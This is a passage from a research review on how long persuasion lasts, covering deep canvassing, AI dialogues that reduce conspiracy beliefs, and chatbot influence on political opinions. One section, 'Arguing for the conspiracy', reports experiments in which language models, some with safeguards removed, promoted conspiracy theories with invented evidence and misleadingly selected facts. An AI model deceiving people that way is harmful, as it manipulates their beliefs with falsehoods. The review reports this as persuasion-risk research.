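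The subject of the conversations may explain the difference. Americans had argued about immigration for decades, whereas in 2015 many Miami voters were apparently unsure what "transgender" meant. Broockman and Kalla suggested that attitudes towards transgender people might be less entrenched than attitudes towards other groups. If the later experiments on transgender people also found small effects, the subject can't be the full explanation, though by then the public had heard much more about the issue. The canvassers may also have mattered. The Miami project was a joint effort with the organisation that had developed the method, and Broockman told Chipman that more experienced canvassers seemed to be more effective. An organisation that has to train 230 people in seven places will probably end up with canvassers closer to the average.

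The later figure is the safer guide for planning a campaign because it is based on many more conversations. The advertisements in Texas moved voters by almost 5 points, but the effect was gone a week later. Deep canvassing seems to move people less at first than a good advertisement does, but the change is still there months later.

### Which parts of the conversation matter

A deep canvassing conversation combines several techniques, so an experiment on the whole conversation can't show which of them work. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, therefore tested conversations with some of the techniques removed, in three field studies and a survey experiment. They distinguish three uses of stories:

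- In analogic perspective-taking, the voter recalls an experience of his own that resembles what members of the group go through.
- In vicarious perspective-giving, the voter describes the experiences of someone he knows who belongs to the group.
- In perspective-getting, the voter hears about the experiences of someone in the group.

Conversations that used only perspective-getting durably reduced prejudice, and the field studies found no loss of effect when canvassers left out the other two strategies. In one of these studies, canvassers in California and Tennessee talked to voters about undocumented immigrants in early 2020, and 48 percent of the conversations were with Republicans or conservatives.

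This was surprising because Broockman and Kalla had first described the method differently. In 2016 Broockman told Chipman that the most important part was getting voters to tell stories about discrimination in their own lives, and that the canvasser's message was unlikely to be what mattered. Seven years later, the canvasser's story appeared to be enough without one from the voter. The earlier paper had acknowledged that its experiment could not identify what caused the effect, though most of the canvassers' training had focused on getting voters to tell their stories.

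Advocates of deep canvassing have long stressed that canvassers should listen without judging, and many researchers expect this to make people less defensive. Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Porat tested the idea in *Listen for a change?* (2025). They hired professional canvassers to hold video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans. According to AlphaGalileo's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, a press release about the study, the topic was whether unauthorised immigrants should pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser would tell a story about an unauthorised immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser would practise attentive, non-judgemental listening.

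The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, right after the conversation and five weeks later. Good listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about the subject, but it did not make the story more persuasive. That result further weakens the politeness explanation, because people who liked the canvasser more did not give more of the answers the canvasser wanted. It also complicates the theory that people keep a new attitude because they thought hard while forming it.

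The finding about listening is less certain than the finding about stories because it depends on comparing the story's effect in one half of the sample with its effect in the other half. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 0.09 standard deviations either way, even if the attitude index was as stable as the one in the abortion study. The study could therefore have missed an added effect of listening as large as the entire effect in the 2020 experiments. Listening might also matter in ways a video experiment can't capture. These participants had already agreed to a conversation, whereas a voter on his doorstep can close the door on a canvasser who doesn't seem interested in him.

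These experiments suggest a simpler method than the one in Miami. Telling a true story about a member of the group seems to produce most of the effect, while argument alone produces none. The canvasser's identity also seems to matter little. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* pools eight experiments on transgender people, abortion, immigration and hostility between political parties. Some used trained canvassers at the door, others video calls between ordinary people. The experiments did not reliably show that people were more persuasive when they shared characteristics with their listener, although most of the campaigners and scholars surveyed had expected this. An organisation can therefore send whichever canvassers it has, and researchers have since tried the method with language models, which have no demographic characteristics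 to share.

### Tests on other subjects and by other teams

The method does not work on every issue. Broockman told Chipman that he had run a similar experiment on abortion and found no effect. One difference is that the successful experiments tried to change how people felt about a group, such as immigrants, while abortion divides people over an act and its regulation. A story about a woman who had an abortion may arouse as much sympathy as a story about an immigrant without changing the listener's moral objection to abortion. This explanation is a guess, since it is based on one failed experiment.

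Almost all of this evidence comes from Broockman and Kalla. Kalla told Retraction Watch that the two had carried out "at least nine or 10 replications in various forms". There are good reasons to trust their work. They register their plans, check each other's code and have disclosed a failure, and Kalla says he has expected people to double-check his results ever since they exposed LaCour. But when one team runs most of the experiments, a shared flaw is a bigger risk than fraud. The team tends to reuse its recruitment methods, survey questions and contacts among advocacy groups, and its own replications can't rule out a flaw in any of these, because the flaw could affect every experiment that shares it.

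A different team, based at UCLA, tested deep canvassing on a harder subject in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025). They tested whether conversations could increase support for jailing fewer people, using a placebo group, a plan registered in advance and three follow-up surveys of voters. Canvassers explicitly discussed racism against Black people in the criminal justice system in half of the treatment conversations and didn't mention race in the other half. Both versions raised support for reducing the jail population and for related policies, although earlier research had often found that discussing racism had no effect or provoked a backlash.

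The increase was clear a week later, but little of it lasted after participants saw a counter-message or by the final survey, six months after the conversation. Both results are worse than Miami's. Part of the reason may be that the researchers measured support for policies, which was also the weaker outcome in Miami. People also hear about crime and policing constantly, as they do about candidates in the autumn before an election, so other messages had many more chances to weaken the effect.

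The longer wait could explain the rest. The Miami surveys stopped at three months, the immigration surveys at about four, and those in the listening experiment at five weeks. Only the jail trial surveyed voters again after half a year, and none of these experiments has tested whether a doorstep conversation can reduce prejudice for a year, as LaCour claimed.

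## Do dialogues with language models reduce conspiracy beliefs for months?

Deep canvassing changes how people feel about a group, whereas arguing someone out of a conspiracy theory means changing a belief about what happened. Many psychologists expected this to be nearly impossible. According to popular explanations, people hold conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy a need for certainty, control or uniqueness, which counterevidence doesn't address. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier debunking had failed because it used the wrong evidence. Believers often know more about their theory than the person arguing with them, and two believers in the same theory may have quite different reasons for believing it. A general rebuttal can miss a particular person's reasons, but a language model can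 respond to whatever reasons that person gives.

### Eight minutes with a chatbot

In the first of two experiments, 1,055 Americans rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. They were then asked to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, condensed each description into a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The experiment continued with the 72 percent who had described a conspiracy theory and believed it.

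The researchers randomly assigned 60 percent of these believers to a debunking dialogue and the rest to a placebo conversation on a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. For the debunking dialogues, the researchers gave the model the person's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person to drop the theory. If someone had written that burning jet fuel can't melt a skyscraper's steel beams, for example, the model could reply that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes, the person rated the original statement again.

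Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In Study 2, which was larger, the difference was 12.3 points. That study left out the opening list of 15 theories, in case the list had prompted people to name a theory they hardly believed.

News reports usually gave the result as a 20 percent reduction, measured relative to people's starting level of belief. The drop was 21 percent in Study 1 and 19 percent in Study 2. Someone who began at 80 would end at about 64, still thinking the theory was more likely true than false. Some people moved much further. In Study 1, 27 percent of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

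The standardised effect in Study 1 is d = 1.15, about 14 times the 0.08 that Kalla and Broockman found in their larger canvassing experiments. This ratio overstates the difference because the chatbot study kept only people who rated their theory above 50, which reduced the standard deviation to about 15 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the homeless shelter example, the 16.8-point effect would be d = 0.56, still seven times the canvassing effect.

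The dialogues worked on almost every kind of theory, including claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election, where the effect was 10.6 points. They worked less well on people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, who are probably the people a debunking campaign would most want to reach. The effect for this group was 5.8 points, and the lower end of the interval was just above zero.

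### Ten days and two months later

Only Study 1 had follow-up surveys. Costello and colleagues asked participants to rate the same statement again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. At two months the estimated change was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3. Even a loss at the edge of that interval would be only about a seventh of the immediate 16.8-point effect. By contrast, the newspaper opinion pieces in Coppock, Ekins and Kirby's experiment had lost half of their effect after ten days.

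However, this test follows belief over time and does not compare the two groups, so it could miss a fall in the control group's belief. About 14 percent of participants did not complete the follow-up, and the researchers calculated that the effect would still be 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original belief. If this estimate compares the two groups, as the main one does, and people dropped out of both groups equally, the effect among those who completed the follow-up would be about 14.8 points, or 88 percent of the immediate effect.

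The dialogues also weakened belief in theories that participants hadn't discussed. Right after the conversation, treated participants' average rating of the 15 well-known theories was about 3 points lower than before, a fall of 8 percent. Perhaps seeing one theory fail under questioning made people a little more suspicious of others.

### The problem with the data

In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern, a journal's warning that it is investigating a paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned of problems in their public dataset that made some of the published numbers hard to reproduce. They found that they had not applied the screening rules consistently with the paper's description, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the published data. They reported both problems to *Science*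 and said the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying that "none of the findings or conclusions will change".

In September 2026 the team added corrected files to its public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Proper screening leaves 748 participants in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation, compared with 2,190 participants in the original abstract. The archive's summary still includes the claims that belief fell by about 20 percent and that the effect remained after two months, but it has no corrected estimate for the two-month effect. All the earlier figures, including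 those for ten days and two months, come from the uncorrected analysis.

The correction seems unlikely to change the follow-up results much. By the percentages in the original paper, Study 1 had about 762 believers, so its net loss was only about 14, though similar totals don't guarantee that both samples contain the same people. Study 2, which had no follow-up, shrank more, from about 1,477. Unlike LaCour, Costello and his co-authors could give *Science* their raw datasets, and they have posted files so that others can repeat the analysis.

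Other researchers have also found the immediate effect. Brendan Nyhan, a Dartmouth political scientist, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a Dutch and German team, found that chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories about health even though people knew they were talking to an AI. Most of the remaining evidence comes from the original team and its collaborators. For example, *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Dialogues tailored to their claims reduced their confidence more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong. The people who began with the strongest beliefs changed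 the most.

These results make it fairly safe to believe that the dialogues reduce conspiracy beliefs. They add less support for the finding, from a single experiment, that the reduction lasts two months.

### The part played by evidence

Debunking dialogues work mostly through arguments, whereas deep canvassing seems to work through stories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran several versions of the dialogue, each with one feature changed. Participants in the first experiment began with an average belief of about 82.

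| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| The model's answers are half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants are told the model will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| The model uses no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker. In it, the model still told people that their theory was false, but it argued with analogies, stories and appeals to emotion. Someone who thought the September 11 attacks were an inside job might hear about the victims and the firefighters. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific, checkable claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The model did as much to build rapport as in the standard version, so a lack of rapport-building can't explain the weaker result.

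Even the 3.8-point fall may overstate the effect of the stories, because this experiment had no placebo group. In the second experiment, the placebo group chatted about cats and dogs, firefighters or the medical system, and their belief still fell by 1.4 points.

The first experiment could miss fairly large differences between versions of the conversation, since it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Presenting the conversation as a debate could therefore weaken the effect somewhat without the experiment detecting it. The second experiment, which used the newer model GPT-5.2, was more sensitive. The full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8. Relative to the placebo group, the message had an estimated 79 percent of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58 to 101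 percent. Much of the dialogue's effect may come from receiving a relevant answer, which a well-informed person could also write in a letter.

The contrast with canvassing may arise because the two methods change different things. A canvasser's story about an immigrant gives the listener a reason to feel differently about immigrants, but a story like that is poor evidence on a factual question such as how a building collapsed. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the reduction is about the same when people think they are talking to a human expert, which suggests that the content of the answers matters more than who appears to give them.

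*Just the Facts* measured the effects of its versions immediately after the conversation, so these experiments don't show whether the 10.9-point change from evidence would have faded more slowly than the 3.8-point change from stories.

### Antisemitic theories after five weeks

Conspiracy theories about Jews are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice, so belief in them should be harder to change than belief in theories about moon landings. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the method on 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of them. About half of the people who completed the opening survey qualified. Their reasons varied so much that a leaflet could hardly answer them all. For example, 60 percent of the claims they offered in support of the "Great Replacement", a theory that Jewish groups are deliberately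 changing the makeup of the population, were each made by only one person.

One group talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a conspiracy theory they believed, and a placebo group talked with it about working from home. A third group also talked about working from home, but then received a message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. This group helps rule out politeness as the reason people reported less belief, since the message made the researchers' view obvious without giving any evidence. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the placebo conversation and 9.3 points more than the message.

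Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 people rated the same statement again. The treated group's average rating had fallen from 82.3 before the dialogue to 67.4 right after it. It was now 70.3, so 80 percent of the drop remained. But Rabb and colleagues estimate that only 49 percent of the effect relative to the control group remained, mainly because the control group's belief had also fallen.

The control group talked only about working from home, which gave them no new reason to doubt their conspiracy theory. But they had entered the experiment because they rated the theory highly on a particular day, and some had rated it higher than they usually would. A month later, those people gave a more typical rating, a pattern called regression to the mean. It would have lowered the treated group's ratings too, so part of their lasting change would have happened without any debunking. If half of the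 13.1-point effect remained, the control group must have fallen by roughly 5 or 6 points.

The figure of 49 percent estimates how well each person's immediate change predicts the same person's change a month later, so it isn't a retention ratio in the usual sense. The researchers took the method from work on AI and voters. The result is 1 if everyone keeps all of their change and 0 if everyone loses it. The interval is narrow, from 0.45 to 0.53, but it doesn't account for errors in the method itself. Suppose a woman is in a hurry after the dialogue and sets the slider 5 points lower than she means to, then answers carefully at the follow-up. The method counts those 5 points as lost persuasion, although they never reflected a change in her belief. Random errors like this make the estimate too low. It could also be too high if something other than the dialogue changed people's beliefs during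 the first survey and still affected them a month later. The groups also differed significantly at the follow-up when compared directly, so some of the change had lasted.

Participants in the 2024 experiment also had to believe their theory to take part, so the control group there may have drifted in the same way. In the treated group's ratings alone, nearly all of the change remained after two months in that experiment, and 80 percent after five weeks in this one. The studies therefore differ less than comparing "no change" with "49 percent" suggests. Even 49 percent is as good as the best result for written messages after a month, and the immediate effect was much larger than most.

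Although the debunking dialogue changed the belief, people's ratings of Jews across the whole sample were about the same after it as after the placebo conversation. Among the 266 people who initially rated Jews below 50 on a 100-point scale, the dialogue raised the rating by 7.3 points. By the method just described, 53 percent of that change lasted a month, but the groups no longer differed significantly when compared directly. With so few people, a real effect of 3 or 4 points would be hard to detect.

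### Theories about events in the news

A language model can draw on decades of investigation when discussing an old conspiracy theory, but has little to draw on in the days after an assassination. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the method about a week after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024 and about a week after another killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They used Google's Gemini models, whose training data predated the events, so they added summaries of the known facts to the models' instructions. Gemini still told participants in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered.

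The dialogues reduced belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and by 7.5 points after Kirk's death, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. They also worked better than a list of 15 facts with citations. Both effects are about half the size of those for established theories, as one would expect if the dialogues persuade mainly through evidence. But the effect was hardly larger for Kirk's death, even though much more was known about his killer than about the man who shot at Trump. In the Trump conversations, the model relied less on facts and more on arguing that it was too early to be sure. That argument may be persuasive when the believer has little evidence either.

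The follow-ups one and two months later covered new conspiracy theories instead of the original ones, so they tested whether the dialogue made people less receptive to conspiracy theories in general.

Two months after the first attack on Trump, police arrested a second man with a gun near Trump. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about it. The odds of thinking the truth would be hidden from most of the public were about half as high in the debunking group as in the control group. This is a striking result for a seven-minute conversation about something else, but the researchers had not preregistered the first study.

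The second follow-up was registered and larger, but its results were weaker. About a month after the Kirk conversations, 872 people answered questions about a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan. Belief in a conspiracy behind that attack was 0.5 points lower in the debunking group (interval −3.3 to 2.4). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, which was barely significant. Adjusting for who had come back reduced this difference to 2.3 points, which was not significant but is close to the 2.5 points that the same paper cites from the 2024 study.

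They also predicted later change from earlier change. About 12 percent of a person's change of mind about Kirk showed up in beliefs about the church attack, and 19 percent in beliefs about other theories. These figures are much lower than the 49 percent for antisemitic theories, but they measure how far a change spread to other beliefs. Someone could remain entirely convinced that Kirk's killer had acted alone and still suspect a cover-up in Michigan. It is unknown how long these participants kept their new view of the original shootings.

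### Arguing for the conspiracy

Persuasion through evidence might favour the truth, since true claims should have more and better evidence, but only if people can tell real evidence from invented evidence during a conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In most versions of the experiment, they explicitly allowed the model to make things up.

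The table shows the average change in belief, in points, from before to after the conversation, because the researchers did not include a placebo group to compare with. Beliefs in earlier placebo groups had hardly changed.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
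| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Most models could raise belief about as much as they could lower it. In the two versions where GPT-4o could invent evidence, people rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for the conspiracy theory than against it. They also said it told them more they hadn't heard before, which is easier to do with invented evidence.

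Limiting GPT-4o to true claims reduced its ability to mislead people by about two thirds and barely changed its ability to debunk. This was partly because the model declined to argue for the conspiracy theory in 15 percent of the conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did comply, it still raised belief somewhat by selecting true facts that sound suspicious out of context. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories despite instructions to promote them, and people's belief fell by 14 points.

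After the conversation, the researchers told participants who had heard the AI argue for the conspiracy theory that it might have lied to them. GPT-4o then corrected the false claims one by one in a second conversation. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That person's belief rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o argued for the theory, and fell to 10 after the correction. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, leaving participants 5.8 points below their starting level. With standard GPT-4o, they ended 3.2 points below it.

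The raised beliefs could be corrected, at least within the hour. But the conditions for correction were about as favourable as they can be. The correction came minutes after the lies, told people that they had probably been deceived, and was delivered by a model that had the whole earlier conversation and could rebut each claim. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to see even a general article on the subject weeks later. The researchers also measured belief straight after the correction, so they can't tell whether any of the false belief later returned.

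No follow-up measured how long the raised belief would have lasted without a correction. The two-month result doesn't answer this, because it concerns people who already believed a theory and heard accurate arguments against it, while these participants started out unsure and heard arguments that were often false. It is therefore unknown whether persuasion lasts longer when the arguments are accurate.

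There are weak hints that debunking lasts longer than persuasion towards a conspiracy theory. With the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. This difference would help debunking last longer if people hold on to large changes, but larger effects faded faster in Hill and colleagues' research on advertising. Debunking also had a much larger effect on what people were willing to say publicly. The share who would post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking, and rose by at most 9 points after a model had argued for the theory. People may not have held their new suspicions very firmly, or they may only have been worried about embarrassing themselves.

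A direct test would have to leave people misled for weeks before asking them again. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues corrected all participants before the survey ended, and an ethics board seems unlikely to allow a delay with beliefs of this kind.

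## How much of a language model's effect on political opinions survives?

Political opinions are a harder test of whether a chatbot's influence lasts than beliefs about, say, a moon-landing conspiracy, which people will probably hear little more about once they give it up. Someone persuaded to support a new tax will keep hearing arguments about taxes. Several teams have followed up with people whose political views a language model had changed, most after about a month and one after up to ten months.

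### The first month

The shortest follow-up measured feelings about political opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a chatbot for five minutes, either about cats and dogs or about how Republicans think about environmental policy. The conversation about Republicans made Democrats feel warmer towards them, but most of the effect was gone a week later. The researchers had expected this, because people form their feelings about the other party over years and the news reinforces them daily. When they combined this follow-up with another (1,467 people in total), a small effect remained, mainly among the half of participants with more extreme views.

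Language models' effects on opinions about policies have faded more slowly than an effect that loses more than half its size each week, which would have at most about 5 percent left after a month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. The first experiment, which began in December 2024, included a follow-up after one month. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a language model that argued for one side, and rated the policy again. They could have two such conversations. The first conversation was about one of ten policies, which the researchers chose partly because support for them was moderate and could move either way. The second was about a policy from a much wider range.

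GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.8 points in the first conversation and 9.0 in the second, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 3.2 points (36%) and 3.8 points (42%) of those effects remained. The two sets of policies gave similar results, so the share that lasts probably doesn't depend much on which policies the researchers picked.

Some participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and half of that effect, 3.0 points, remained after a month. Newspaper opinion pieces tested by Coppock and colleagues kept the same share. The paper's reported 41 percent advantage for conversation implies somewhat larger effects for both formats, but the figures given here come directly from its results tables. The conversation had a larger initial effect but kept a smaller share of it, so its lead over the message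 shrank from 2.9 points to about 0.1 after a month. This drop was statistically significant, though the estimates are imprecise enough that the conversation could still have been a point or more ahead. If the result holds, a chatbot's ability to reply adds mostly short-lived persuasion, and someone who wants to change opinions for a month could do nearly as well with a leaflet, provided people read it.

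Walter's experiment on aid to Ukraine is the best evidence that people were not just repeating the answer the researchers wanted, because he disguised his follow-up as an unrelated survey. His 811 participants talked for up to six minutes with either a persuasive or a neutral version of GPT-4o. He instructed only the persuasive version to move people towards the middle, and gave it a list of fact-checked arguments to use. Everyone then described their favourite holiday before giving their opinion again, so even the immediate measurement did not come straight after the arguments. The effect was still significant about a month later. In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with a plain list of the same arguments and with human persuaders who earned a dollar if they succeeded. All three reduced polarisation by about the same amount, although people enjoyed talking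 to the chatbot more.

### Voters and candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tried to change how people would vote in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and followed up the American participants more than a month later. In the American experiment, a language model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). There was no placebo group, so the effect is the gap in ratings between people who heard the case for Harris and those who heard the case for Trump. Among participants who returned for the follow-up, the gap immediately after the conversation was about 2.4 points, judging from the figures in the supplement. That is much smaller than the effects on opinions about British policies, as one would expect when nearly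 everyone already has an opinion of both candidates.

Lin and colleagues estimate that 34 percent of the change in political opinions persisted (interval 23 to 44 percent). They used the method that Rabb and colleagues later applied to antisemitic conspiracy theories. If the roughly 16 percent of participants who did not return had all gone back to their original view, the figure would be 25 percent. Comparing the two groups directly gives 26 percent, which was not significantly different from zero.

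Lin and colleagues tested their method against a direct comparison in 400 simulated scenarios in which part of an effect persists. Their method detected the persistence in 85 percent of the scenarios, and the direct comparison detected it in 41 percent. However, the simulated people answer the first two surveys without error, so the simulations can't show how much careless answers would distort the estimate.

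Direct comparisons can be erratic when effects are small, as the results for vote choice show. Right after the conversation, the pro-Harris model had raised the share of people who would vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points relative to the pro-Trump model, and the pro-Trump model had raised Trump's share by 2.2. At the follow-up, the difference for Harris was 3.0 points and the difference for Trump was 0.04. Both later estimates have margins of error of about 2.5 points, so chance could easily explain why nearly all of the Harris effect appears to have lasted and almost none of the Trump effect does.

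### A chatbot and a teacher

Joshua Kalla, who had tested deep canvassing with Broockman, also helped compare chatbots with human persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 5,198 Americans whether unauthorised immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Some participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to listen, show understanding, build rapport and respond to objections. These instructions drew heavily on training materials for canvassers. Others watched a three-minute video, which earlier research had found unusually persuasive, of a teacher describing students who did well at school but couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. A placebo group watched an unrelated video.

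The researchers averaged answers to three questions about benefits for immigrants, each on a five-point scale. The chatbot raised support by 0.363 of a point and the teacher by 0.349. When 3,412 people answered again five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196, so 57 percent of the chatbot's effect and 56 percent of the teacher's remained. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or a human made no difference at either time.

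These ratios are higher than those in the British experiments, but they depend on how opinion is measured. The share of people who agreed that the students should pay the lower fees initially rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points (38 percent) remained. Someone who moves from "disagree" to "agree" and then back to "neither" keeps half of the change on the five-point scale but no longer counts among those who agree. The index also includes two questions about other benefits. The standard errors suggest that the immediate effects include the third of participants who never came back, so neither figure is a true retention ratio.

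Chen and colleagues used the 5 points that remained to estimate the cost of winning over a voter. A conversation with someone recruited through a survey website costs about $2.39, or $48 per additional supporter. With the immediate effect of 13 points, it would have been $18. They put the cost of video advertising at $100 per supporter, but they assumed that an advertisement has only 1 percent of the effect in real life that it has in a survey, while a chatbot has its full effect. The 1 percent figure was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked. The median guess of 14 percent would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per supporter, less than the $48 for a chatbot.

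### Ten months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes by far the longest follow-up. Kobi Hackenburg, who also led the earlier British experiments, compared how well language models and people persuade. The people included ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. In the first three of four studies, participants exchanged messages about one of ten British policies with a person or a language model, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

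The researchers told the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade with information. In the first two studies, the models moved opinion by about 14 points. The championship debaters moved it 6 points less, and they were still about 4 points behind after practising with a coaching tool that let them argue against the AI. The AI's main advantage was that it wrote more, and faster. Its messages averaged nearly 300 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

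In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the first three studies again rated the policies they had discussed. The median delay was ten months for the first two studies and five months for the third. The researchers calculated the immediate and later effects from the same conversations.

| | Right after | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
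|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The AI kept 14 percent of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5 percent, but this is weak evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer. Dividing the ends of each interval by the immediate effect gives a range of 3 to 26 percent for the AI and from below zero to 26 percent for the human persuaders. If both had kept 14 percent, the human effect would now be 1.0 points and the AI's lead would be 0.8 points, both within their intervals. So the AI may still be ahead only because it persuaded people more initially.

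The follow-up gives no sign that the AI's effect faded faster than the human effect. The researchers had some reason to expect that it would, because people have little time to think critically about a rapid stream of long messages, and earlier studies found that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner. As in the canvassing experiments, the long delay makes it unlikely that politeness explains the results.

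The first three studies had at least 4,000 participants, so at least three in ten did not return. The researchers checked in three ways whether this had distorted the comparison between AI and human persuaders. First, they compared return rates and found no difference between the two groups. Second, they gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones. Third, they calculated bounds on how far the result could shift under unfavourable assumptions about who was missing. The AI's lead remained in the second and third checks.

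These checks support the 1.5-point lead more than the 1.9-point effect, which depends on a comparison with the control group. If people who liked a policy were slightly more likely to return after arguing about it than after chatting about something else, that could account for part of such a small effect. The statistical model adjusts for each person's opinion before the conversation, which removes the most obvious distortion of this kind. But the interval begins at 0.4, so a small remaining bias would be enough to make the AI's effect indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also didn't preregister the follow-up, although they reused the statistical models they had registered for the original studies.

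### Donations

The fourth study tested whether persuasion changes what people do. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6, which explained what a donation could achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence.

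About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the second donation. The AI's lead had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so at most about a third of the original lead could have survived.

This is hard to compare with the results for opinions, because some people may have valued the charity as highly as they did after the first conversation but felt that they had already given. Fading also matters less when persuasion leads to an immediate act. The charity kept the first donations, just as a candidate keeps the votes of people who were briefly impressed by an advertisement.

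### The shape of the decline

The table lists the results for political opinions in order of delay. Effects are in points on a 100-point scale unless the table gives another unit.

| Persuader and subject | Delay | Immediate effect | Retained effect | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aid to Ukraine | 29 days | 0.39 of a step on a seven-point scale | still significant | – |
| GPT-4o, ten British policies | 1 month | 8.8 | 3.2 | 0.36 |
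| GPT-4o, many British policies | 1 month | 9.0 | 3.8 | 0.42 |
| Message by GPT-4o, ten British policies | 1 month | 6.1 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Language model, Harris or Trump | over 1 month | about 2.4 | about 0.8 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, benefits for immigrants | 5 weeks | 0.363 of a step on a five-point scale | 0.206 | 0.57 |
| Teacher's video, benefits for immigrants | 5 weeks | 0.349 of a step | 0.196 | 0.56 |
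| Newer models, ten British policies | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.14 |
| Human persuaders, ten British policies | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

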